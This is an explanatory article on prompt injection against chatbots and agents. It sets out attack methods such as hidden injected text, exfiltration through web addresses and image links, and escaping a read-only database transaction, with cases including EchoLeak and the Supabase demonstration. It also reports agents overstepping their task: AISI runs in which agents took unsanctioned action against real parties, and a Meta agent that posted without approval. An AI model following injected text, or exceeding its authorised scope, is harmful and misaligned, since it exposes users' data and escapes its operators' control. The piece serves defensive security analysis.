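# How damage grows from a hijacked chatbot to a hijacked AI agent with write access to production systems

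## What it means to hijack a chatbot or an agent

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The attacker supplies words that make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. A system that acts on these instructions has been hijacked. Since the term was coined in 2022, companies have connected language models to databases, mailboxes, payment systems and cloud accounts. A chatbot only outputs text to a user's screen, while an agent chooses and makes calls to other software to carry out a task. An injected sentence that produces one bad answer in a chatbot can cause a company to lose its customer records if it reaches an agent with the right credentials.

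### From text to tool calls

A chatbot generates text from its context, which consists of the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the application has added. The software splits this context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then repeatedly computes a likely next token and adds it to the sequence until the answer is complete. In the simplest case, the answer appears on the screen and nothing further happens until a person acts on it.

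An agent puts the same model inside a loop. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, published in January 2026, describes the loop in Codex, the company's coding agent. Each run of the model ends in either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The agent software carries out the command, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The loop stops when the model produces a message for the user with no further tool request. OpenAI notes that a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls.

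The result of every call becomes part of the text that the model continues, so the contents of a web page or a database record can shape the next call. The model needs no password of its own. It outputs a structured request, and the surrounding program executes it with credentials that the operator has stored. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the credential is a fixed key, possession of the key is enough to authorize a call, and the service receiving it cannot distinguish a call made for the user from one caused by an attacker's text.

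An agent's authority is everything its credentials and tools allow it to do, which is often far more than its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of a calendar bot that can open everyone's meetings when it only needs those of the person asking. Security writers use "blast radius" to mean the data, systems and people that a hijacked system can affect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations in August 2026 to include keys, access grants and logged-in sessions in the blast radius.

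### Instructions hidden in data

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the malicious instruction into the conversation. In an indirect injection, the attacker needs no access to the conversation and instead plants the instruction in something the system will read while serving another person. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, replies from other programs and database records as possible places. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) treats this as a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page contains, but not what a visitor's assistant does next. Agents are more exposed than chatbots partly because they read more material. One task may involve dozens of tool outputs, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) observes, and an attacker could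 control any of them.

A model may obey a sentence in a document because it receives the document and its instructions as a single run of tokens. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, gives a harmless example. A recruiter's program sends a model a CV with an instruction to score whether it meets the requirements. The candidate has hidden a line of text in the file asking to be approved for interview. A human who found that line would treat it as an odd part of the CV and go on scoring. The model computes what is likely to follow all the text, including the hidden line, and that may well be a favourable verdict.

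Databases have a weakness that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine can never interpret the input as a command. David C argues that this separation can't be built into a language model, because the model has no internal categories for instructions and data and only predicts the next token.

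Developers can label outside content as data, or train a model to give the operator's instructions precedence over anything it finds in a document. Surapani and colleagues accept that such measures lower the rate at which models obey injected text. But the labels are only more text, and the training makes failures rarer without ruling them out. A failure rate of a few per cent is tolerable when the outcome is a poor paragraph, but much less so when it is an irreversible action, since the attacker can try again.

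### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing file. Anyone who ran the compiler could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, so the debugging output replaced the billing information.

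Hardy could not blame any line of code. The output routine was correct until the staff widened the compiler's permissions. From then on the compiler held authority from both the user who ran it and the company that had installed it, and it had no way to mark which authority it was using for which file. Hardy does not claim that the user meant any harm. A confused deputy is a privileged program that somebody induces to use its authority for a person who lacks it, and a file name can be enough to do this.

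An agent can be misused in the same way as Hardy's compiler. Surapani and colleagues describe a constructed case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but the read-only restriction is lost in the handoff. The payment service then receives a valid credential and executes the order. Every check passes because the checks establish which program is calling, not whose text led to the call. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which behaved the same way each time, a model chooses its actions probabilistically, based on everything in its context. The hostile request is also embedded in ordinary prose, where no fixed rule can reliably detect it.

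### The NCSC's worst-case rule

Hardy's compiler could be fixed, and his remedy was to replace its general permission with a separate reference for each file that both identified the file and carried the right to write to it. David C argues that language models are different because they are "inherently confusable": the confusion lies in how a model processes text, so a developer can reduce the risk but not remove it. He presents this as his own view and hedges it, writing that injection "may never be totally mitigated".

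When software calls tools based on a model's output, the severity of an injection is the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. It doesn't depend on how clever the injected text is or how good the model is. Assessing it means listing the tools and credentials and working out what a hostile person could do with them. Surapani and colleagues reach the same position from access control theory, holding that severity grows with the authority available at the moment of compromise.

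This is an upper limit on the damage. A real injection may do less because it fails or gets only halfway, or because the attacker does not know which tools the agent has. However, assessing each tool separately can easily set the limit too low. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable alone, but an agent that can do both can email the file to someone outside the company. The rule has to cover all the tools together, including any added since the last review.

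The scope of "inherently" can also be disputed, since it describes the model, and the system around the model need not share the defect. Surapani and colleagues note that a confused deputy could not arise if every component could use only the authority attached to a specific reference it held, much as Hardy wanted. However, they found no framework for agents that enforces this from end to end. The rule still holds despite this objection. A tool that can refund at most £50 limits the loss to £50 per call, whoever controls the agent, which is why David C's design advice concentrates on limits outside the model.

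### Three causes of damage

An agent can do harm without an attacker. The NCSC asks organisations to consider what would happen if an agent "misunderstood its task, exceeded its intended scope or was manipulated", according to guidance quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. These are separate causes, but incident reports often don't distinguish between them.

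Manipulation means that the agent acts on an attacker's instruction. The attacker can be an insider. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company machines. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because it has permission to, even though the insider does not.

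In an error, the agent pursues the task it was given but produces a result nobody wanted, for instance because it misread an ambiguous request or relied on a fact the model made up.

An agent exceeds its task when it takes steps that nobody asked for or approved, usually because they help it reach its goal. In a small case reported in Australia in August 2026, an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant could not undo the removal, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). A more serious case arose in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of several models with internet access open and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people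 and organisations outside the exercise. The institute found no resulting real-world harm. Exceeding a task is not always clearly distinct from error here, since in some runs a faulty task description had led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its limits.

Agents' errors and overreach are good evidence of what their access allows. A database carries out a valid command to delete a table regardless of why the agent sent it. If an agent wipes out a company's records by mistake, its credentials were sufficient to do so, and an attacker who hijacked it would have had the same power. Such accidents may understate the danger, because a mistake affects whatever the task happened to involve, while an attacker picks the target. They therefore give a lower bound on the possible damage, whereas the NCSC's rule gives the upper bound.

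These accidents are not evidence of how often attacks succeed, because none of them involved an attempted injection. AISI's 10 runs in 122 are not an attack success rate either, and AISI cautions that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is in other conditions.

Researchers have to stage attacks to measure success rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent had tools for fields such as shopping, health care and finance, in 15 it worked in code repositories, and in 8 it operated a computer by screen and mouse. Contestants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more than most real attackers know. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* cites benchmark success rates above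 60 per cent, and 50 to 80 per cent for coding agents in commercial use. Such figures apply to the models, tasks and attackers tested, and are only a rough guide to how often attacks would succeed against a particular company's agent.

### One retailer, four setups

An invented retailer has 200,000 customers, takes 500 orders an hour and runs one support assistant on its website. To show how the assistant's authority affects the damage from a hijack, the example changes only what the assistant can access. The model and the injected instruction stay the same throughout.

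- Text only: the assistant answers from the conversation and the shop's public help pages, and its output goes to the customer's screen and nowhere else.
- Read access: the assistant can also query the customer database, with a credential that opens all 200,000 records although a conversation rarely calls for more than one.
- Write access: the credential now lets the assistant create, change and delete records as well, among them the orders that keep arriving at 500 an hour.
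- Cloud control: the assistant holds credentials for the cloud account that hosts the database, so its tool calls can alter or remove the servers, storage and permissions on which the shop runs.

In the terms used above, the text-only assistant is a chatbot and the other three are agents. The harm a hijacking would do to the retailer in each setup also depends on other factors, such as how long it goes unnoticed.

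Few retailers would knowingly give a help desk the credentials in the cloud setup, but an agent's permissions tend to accumulate. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that grants a purchasing agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews the permissions only once, at launch. Surapani and colleagues add that an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email, files or payments through a change in its list of tools, without a new code release. A retailer could reach the fourth setup in this way, adding one convenient permission at a time while its staff still thought of the assistant as a chatbot.

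## What a hijacked chatbot can do

Most of the harm that a hijacked chatbot can do comes through people who act on its output. The retailer's text-only assistant has no tools to misuse, but some customers act on what it tells them. The NCSC's worst-case rule, read strictly, would leave out this harm and put the damage close to zero.

The type of injection largely determines whom it can harm. In a direct injection, the reply appears on the attacker's own screen, so the company is usually the only possible victim. An indirect injection shows the attacker's words to a customer who asked an ordinary question and has no reason to suspect the answer.

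### Offensive replies and leaked instructions

In January 2024, London musician Ashley Beauchamp asked the chatbot of DPD, a parcel delivery company, for help. It could not connect him to a person, so he began asking it for other things. It swore when he asked it to, despite a rule against swearing, and wrote a poem about how useless it was (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *AI chatbot calls itself ‘useless,’ writes elaborate poem about its shortcomings*). Beauchamp posted the exchange on X. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat. The bot seemed to be back online within days.

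The replies embarrassed DPD only because Beauchamp published them. A company can stop this kind of harm by switching the bot off, although it can't withdraw the screenshots. With an indirect injection, the offensive text could reach a customer who had done nothing to provoke it, and upset them even if nobody published it.

A user may also get a chatbot to reveal the operator's standing instructions, which are part of its context. These often cover mundane matters, such as tone of voice or subjects to avoid, but they can help an attacker work out which rules to get around. The danger is greater if a developer has put a secret in them, such as an unadvertised discount code or the key to another service. The company loses nothing until somebody uses the code or key, and it can end the harm by cancelling it. Deleting it from the instructions is not enough, because the attacker already has a copy.

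### Promises in the company's name

In December 2023 Chris White, a software engineer, noticed that the chat window on the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, ran on ChatGPT. He asked it to write a computer program, and it did. His screenshots went viral, according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), and other people began to test the bot. One of them, Chris Bakke, told it to end every reply by saying that the reply was a legally binding offer, however ridiculous the question. He then offered one dollar for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, and the bot accepted. VentureBeat's *A Chevy for $1* gives the car's starting list price as $58,195.

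The dealer did not honour the offer to sell Bakke the car, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, and Business Insider notes that the offer was not legally binding. Fullpath, the company that supplied the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site.

Fullpath's chief executive played down the episode in *What Really Happened When Fullpath’s ChatGPT Chatbot Went Viral* (Horwitz, 2023). He counted 3,000 attempts to make the bot output silly things and wrote that 99 per cent of them failed, which would leave about 30 successes. The figures are the vendor's own, from a post that also advertised a free trial, but Business Insider looked at some of the logs and confirmed that the bot had often refused. The successes brought the dealer some ridicule, and it temporarily lost the use of its chatbot. They could have done far more harm if the bot had been able to issue a sales contract.

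Air Canada had to pay for a chatbot's wrong answer, although nobody had attacked the bot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. Its reply indicated that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. A page linked from the same reply explained that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference between that price and the reduced fare.

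Moffatt took the case to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a false or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

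Rivers calculated that the two flights would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate and awarded the difference of C$650.88. With interest and tribunal fees, Air Canada had to pay C$812.02.

The ruling has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, which may not have been a language model. The reasoning about reliance is still useful for thinking about injections. Bakke had dictated the terms of his own offer, so he could hardly claim to have relied on it. A customer who receives a false promise because a third party planted an instruction is in much the same position as Moffatt. The company might answer that it had taken reasonable care to prevent injections, but Rivers did not have to consider that defence.

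In either case, nobody loses money until the customer acts on the promise, for instance by buying a ticket. Once the company learns of the promise, it can end the harm by correcting the bot and compensating those who relied on it. An Air Canada representative admitted on 8 February 2023 that the bot had used "misleading words", almost three months after Moffatt's conversation and three days after Moffatt emailed a screenshot of it.

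### One poisoned page, many users

A payment of C$812.02 is trivial for an airline, but a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people. Bakke's instruction affected only his own conversation, whereas an attacker who puts a single instruction on a web page can affect everyone whose assistant reads that page.

The expected number of people harmed is roughly *n* × *p* × *q*. Here *n* is the number of users whose assistant reads the page, *p* is the share of those cases in which the model follows the hidden instruction, and *q* is the share of misled users who act on the answer.

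Suppose the retailer lets customers post comments under its help pages, and its text-only assistant reads them. An attacker posts a comment that makes the assistant give out a false telephone number for refunds. If 1,000 customers ask about refunds before anyone notices, the assistant follows the comment half the time, and one in 20 of the misled customers calls the number, then 25 people reach a fraudster, even though the attacker never touches the customer database. The retailer can end the harm by deleting the comment and warning customers, but its staff may be slow to notice because each false answer appears in a private conversation.

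These numbers are invented, and *n* is especially hard to estimate for a page on the open web. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, 2026) tested attacks through a blog page, but it assumed that a search engine would recommend the page to victims and did not measure how many people the page would reach.

A weakness can also spread because many companies buy the same product. Horwitz estimated that several hundred dealers used Fullpath's chatbots, and VentureBeat reported similar incidents at other dealers, some of which also disabled their bots. Somebody had to type the request into each of these bots, whereas a poisoned page needs no further effort from the attacker.

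### Advice that a user carries out

A hijacked chatbot with no access to a system can still damage it through a user who has access. For example, the chatbot might give a customer a link to a fake login page. The attack works only if the customer opens the link and enters a password, and the company can limit the harm by resetting the password and getting the page taken down. Technical advice can do more damage because the person following it may be an engineer with wide permissions.

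Something close to this happened at Meta in March 2026, again without an attacker. The Information first reported it from internal messages and an incident report. An engineer had asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, the answer contained inaccurate information and another employee acted on it. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data they had no permission to see. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours.

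Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale. A spokesperson confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled". The company also said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

The agent exceeded its task by posting the answer to a forum, and the answer was wrong. Posting to a forum is a tool call, so the agent was not a text-only chatbot. But a person made the change that exposed the data, and a chatbot could have given the same advice. Meta's spokesperson told reporters that the agent had only answered a question and that further checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident. Meta has an obvious interest in blaming human error, though its description is consistent with the reported sequence of events.

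Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent had needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output". He called this a fundamentally different threat from the one most organisations plan for. That seems overstated, since fraudsters have long emailed false instructions to employees. But employees choose to consult an assistant and expect its answers to help them, so they may be less suspicious of it than of an unexpected email.

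Much like Hardy's compiler, the employee at Meta used authority that the source of the request did not have. A company assessing a text-only chatbot therefore needs to consider the permissions of the people who use it. The retailer's customers can change little beyond their own orders. But if the retailer's database administrator asks the same assistant how to fix a fault, a false answer could lead to a change affecting all 200,000 customer records.

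Even so, a human reader is an obstacle for an attacker. The administrator has to read the advice, believe it and carry it out, and may notice at any point that something is wrong. An agent with write access can make the same change without that check.

### Chatbots that can open links

Many products that people call chatbots can also open web pages. Opening a page is a tool call, so these products are agents in the sense used here, even if they can't change anything on the pages they visit. Opening a page can also send data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that visiting a link sends the website the full address requested, which websites commonly log. An address can include a name, a date of birth or other added text. If an injection makes an assistant put private data into an address on the attacker's site and open it, the attacker can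 read the data in the site's log without the user clicking on anything.

Yang and colleagues examined whether an attacker who controlled only a web page could obtain a user's private data from ChatGPT. In their scenario, a user asks the assistant to summarise a page that looks harmless in a browser. The page's styling hides some of its text from the user, but the assistant still reads it. The data comes from the assistant's long-term memory, which holds notes from earlier sessions.

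Their first experiment measured only whether the assistant would follow the injected instruction. In a technique the researchers call exemplification, the injected text presents the user's request and the start of the page as an example that has already been handled. The model then tends to move on to the attacker's instruction. This worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72 per cent). An older technique, which falsely signals that the task is complete, worked in 4 of 136 (3 per cent).

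The second experiment tested the whole chain, using an invented birthday as the private data. The first page directed the assistant to a second page designed to overcome its safety training. The assistant then opened a web address containing the birthday. The server log for 3 February 2026 shows all three requests arriving within five seconds, with the birthday readable in the last one.

This shows that the leak was possible in a deployed product, but Yang and colleagues give no success rate for the full chain. The 72 per cent figure can't be used as one because it comes from a different version of ChatGPT, and because a leak also requires the attack on the model's safety training to work.

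The 72 per cent figure measures how reliably an attack worked against one kind of request, and is weak evidence about others. The researchers used a fixed user request, which an attacker would have to predict, and varied only a small part of the web address between attempts. All the prompts were in Korean, and the researchers found that small differences in tone could affect the outcome.

OpenAI published *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* six days before the date of the server log. The article describes the problem and a safeguard, Safe Url, which tries to detect when information from a conversation would be sent to a third party. When it does, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. Yang and colleagues do not discuss Safe Url, so it is unclear whether their attack got past it or whether it was active in the version they tested.

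By June 2026 OpenAI was also rolling out Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits outgoing requests that could carry sensitive data. In its description, quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI Help*, the company acknowledges that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still affect the accuracy of an answer. The setting makes leaks harder, but it would not stop a hijacked assistant from giving a customer a false telephone number.

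A chatbot may leak data even if it has no tool for opening web pages. Chat programs such as Slack and Discord automatically fetch any link that appears in a conversation to display a title and preview image. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how an injection could exploit this feature. The hijacked chatbot writes a link with private data in the address, and the chat program sends the data to the attacker when it fetches the preview. Developers can prevent this in Slack by turning off previews for messages their software posts.

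The retailer's text-only assistant would have the same weakness if its chat window loaded links or images automatically. An attacker could then obtain whatever a customer had typed, perhaps a name, an address and an order number. Each hijacked conversation would expose one customer's details, far less than an assistant connected to company mail and files could leak.

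## Data breaches through agents that can read company data

In the retailer's second setup, the assistant can query the customer database. When a customer asks where a parcel is, the assistant looks up one order. The database receives only the assistant's query and credential, not the customer's question, and returns whatever the credential permits. A hijacked assistant can therefore request all 200,000 records in a single conversation.

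### Whose permissions the agent uses

A company can give the agent a credential that opens only the logged-in customer's records, or it can let every conversation share one service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. The shared account is easier to set up because the developer stores one password and never has to tell the database which customer is asking. But the agent can then read far more than the customer it is talking to can. TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security business, calls this difference a "privilege gap" in *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* (2026).

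Park points out in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* that ordinary database permissions usually specify which tables an account can open. A support agent needs to read the customer table, so these permissions don't stop it from reading every row.

Row-level security limits which rows each account can see. The retailer could write a rule that allows access to a customer record only if its customer number matches the one in the current session. The database applies the rule to every query, so a hijacked agent that asked for the whole table would get one row.

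Some accounts are exempt from these rules. According to the documentation for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, administrators with "superuser" status and accounts with a special bypass attribute always see every row. A table's owner does too, unless the owner chooses otherwise. If a developer connects the agent through one of these accounts, the rules don't restrict the agent's queries. Customers who log in to the website still see only their own orders, so testing the website would not reveal the problem.

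The rule also fails if the model supplies the customer number, because injected text can make it supply a different one. The software around the model has to take the number from the login. Developers also can't rely on telling the model which tables are off limits. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV* describes an earlier experiment in which Park built a test agent whose instructions prohibited queries on restricted tables. An attacker with an ordinary user's account could still get it to retrieve employee records.

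Even with a credential limited to one customer, an indirect injection could steal the record of the customer using the assistant. Limiting the credential to the user's permissions also does little when the user is an employee whose permissions cover the whole data store, as a developer's often do.

### The lethal trifecta

An agent that reads too much has not yet given anything to an attacker. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", described what else a theft requires in June 2025. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions:

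- Private data: the agent can read information that the attacker wants.
- Untrusted content: text or images that an attacker controls can reach the model.
- A way out: the agent can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A single email tool can provide all three, because it can read private messages, receive mail from strangers and send replies.

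He lists 14 products in which researchers had found this weakness between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. Almost all the vendors fixed it promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But a vendor can only do this for its own product. Many users now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a model use software from different suppliers. A user can combine a tool that reads private files with another that opens web pages, and neither supplier controls the combination.

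### Data sent out through a web address

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research department, told Microsoft that an outsider could extract this material by sending an employee an email. Microsoft finished a fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and its official identifier is CVE-2025-32711. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

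*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the theft worked. The email stayed in the employee's mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject that the email appeared to cover. Copilot then retrieved the email along with genuine company material. Following the attacker's text, it put the most sensitive item it had into the web address of an image. The employee's browser sent the item to the attacker when it tried to load the image. Aim Labs calls this a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link, though they did have to use Copilot.

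The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the conversation and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, the company's shared files or its Teams chats. Copilot could fetch only what the employee had permission to see, and the employee's question influenced what it fetched. One successful attack would therefore have leaked only some of the company's data. An attacker could try again with other emails, and Aim Labs improved its chances by making a single long email appear relevant to many subjects.

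Microsoft had already tried to block both injected instructions and the leaking of data. A filter looked for injected instructions, Copilot removed links to outside websites, and the browser could load images only from approved addresses. Aim Labs got past all three defenses. The list of approved addresses failed because it included a Microsoft service that would fetch content from other sites.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. A later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also records no exploitation in the wild. Its title uses the phrase "real-world" exploit, which is accurate only in the sense that the attack worked against a commercial product that companies were using.

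### Data leaked through a support ticket

If a company shows an agent's output to its customers, an attacker may be able to read stolen data there, without having the agent send it to an outside website. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes a July 2025 demonstration of this by the AI security company General Analysis. The demonstration used Supabase, a service that hosts PostgreSQL databases. A developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions to read a private table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. Cursor does so, and the attacker can read the tokens by opening the ticket.

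Cursor connected to the database through an account exempt from row-level security. A credential limited to the current customer would not have worked because the user was a developer who wanted to see tickets from many customers.

Supabase responded in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which says that nobody had reported a leak of customer data through the company's MCP software. Supabase also rejected the claim that the software bypassed row-level security, which it described as "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the connection in the demonstration had higher privileges. This correctly describes how PostgreSQL works, but because the database's rules exempt certain accounts, a company's tokens can still leak through one of them.

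TrendAI built a similar scenario in 2026. Its simulated software company used an agent to read support tickets and reply in comments that customers could see. The database that held the tickets also held login tokens and keys for other services. Customers could not read these, but the agent's account could. A malicious ticket led the agent to copy every token into a comment in two tool calls.

The connector between this agent and PostgreSQL was supposed to be read-only, which should have stopped the agent from writing the comment. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) had explained the flaw the previous August. The connector ran each query inside a read-only transaction, but a query could end that transaction and then make changes, because the database account's permissions did not prevent them. Datadog recommended restricting those permissions, which would have blocked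 unauthorised changes even after a query ended the transaction.

Anthropic had released the connector as a reference example and archived it in May 2025, but Datadog still counted 21,000 weekly downloads of one version in August. Docker distributed another version, which had over 100,000 downloads, and removed it after TrendAI reported the problem in January 2026. Park cites those downloads to argue that the danger is not hypothetical, but they don't show how many companies connected the software to live data or let outsiders' text reach the agent. Park's subtitle, *Your AI Agent Is Already Compromised*, goes well beyond the evidence, which consists only of simulations.

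TrendAI also simulated an identity check at a bank. A customer uploads a passport image, software extracts the text, and an agent saves the details and shows them to the customer for confirmation. Hidden text in the attacker's passport made the agent copy other customers' passport details into the attacker's record. The confirmation page then displayed those details.

The researchers tested 200 versions of the injected text on 13 models, for 2,600 runs. Most of the major vendors had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one version. This finding does not measure how often the attack succeeded, and TrendAI warns against using the results to rank models.

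The passport case and the token case need different remedies. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part III* recommends denying a support agent all access to the token table because the agent has no reason to read it. An agent that processes passports does need the passport table, so TrendAI recommends row-level security that limits the agent to the current customer's rows. The simulation used SQLite, which has no row-level security. A bank using SQLite would have to change databases or enforce the limit in other software.

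### Does removing one condition suffice?

All four cases had private data, untrusted content and a way out, as the table shows.

| Case | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Company mail, files and chats in Copilot's context | Email from an outsider | Address of an image | None, according to Microsoft |
| Supabase demonstration, 2025 | Credentials for other services | Support ticket | New message in the ticket | None reported, according to Supabase |
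| TrendAI's support agent, 2026 | Login tokens and keys | Support ticket | Comment visible to the customer | None; simulation |
| TrendAI's passport check, 2026 | Other customers' passport details | Uploaded passport | Confirmation page | None; simulation |

Removing any one of the three conditions would have stopped each theft. But companies often limit a condition without removing it, or find that the agent cannot do its job without it.

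Untrusted content is especially hard to remove, because a support agent has to read what customers write and a mail assistant has to read mail from strangers. A company can filter it, but Willison considers a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt independently had a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent. A filter may block similar wording every time, but an attacker can also learn from each failure.

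Willison and Supabase differ on how much a read-only connection helps. Willison writes that it prevents the leak in the Supabase demonstration, because the assistant can no longer write the tokens into a ticket. Supabase still considers injection the main concern in read-only mode. Willison is right about that route, since the attacker gets nothing if the assistant can only show the stolen tokens to the developer. But the developer may also have given the assistant a tool that opens web pages, which the attacker could use to send the tokens out.

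A read-only connection protects data even less when the agent's job is to communicate with outsiders. TrendAI's support agent was meant to answer customers, so any channel it used to post answers could also have carried the tokens. Blocking traffic to unknown websites would not have helped, because the data appeared on the company's own support page.

The most dependable option for such an agent is to reduce the private data it can reach. If the retailer limits the assistant's credential to the logged-in customer's data, an attacker who hijacks their own conversation can get only their own record, whatever text they inject. This limit would not have prevented EchoLeak, because the attacker wanted data that the employee was allowed to see.

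Supabase goes further and recommends never connecting agents to production data. Developers can often use a test copy or anonymised records instead, but the retailer's assistant needs the customer's latest order, which a test copy would not contain. Supabase also advises users to approve each tool call by hand, but warns that they will tire of doing so.

The lethal trifecta applies only to data theft. An attacker can delete records without being able to send them outside the company, so a later design guideline, the Rule of Two, also covers changes to data.

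### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers stole data from organisations that used Drift, an AI chatbot for talking to potential customers. They did this through Drift's connections to other services, not through prompt injection. Many organisations had connected Drift to Salesforce, which stores sales and support records. For each connection, Drift's owner, Salesloft, held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service use an account at another without the password.

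Salesloft kept these tokens in its own cloud environment. *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (SpecterOps, 2025) points out that anyone who broke into that environment could also enter the customers' Salesforce accounts. Most customers had probably thought of Drift as just another approved app.

The security company Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, from March to June 2025. The intruder also entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, according to The Record's *Salesloft*. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the intruder used them to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

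*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the intruder took records of users, accounts, sales and support cases, then searched them for passwords and cloud keys that could open other systems. Tokens for Drift's email connection also gave the intruder access to mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that Google knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The Record later reported his estimate as at least 700 victims. SecurityWeek noted that Salesloft did not give a number. eSecurity Planet's *GitHub Breach Exposed 700+ Companies in Months-Long Attack* counted 22 companies that had publicly confirmed an impact, though other affected companies may never have announced one. The 700 figure is therefore Google's estimate, not a count of confirmed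 thefts.

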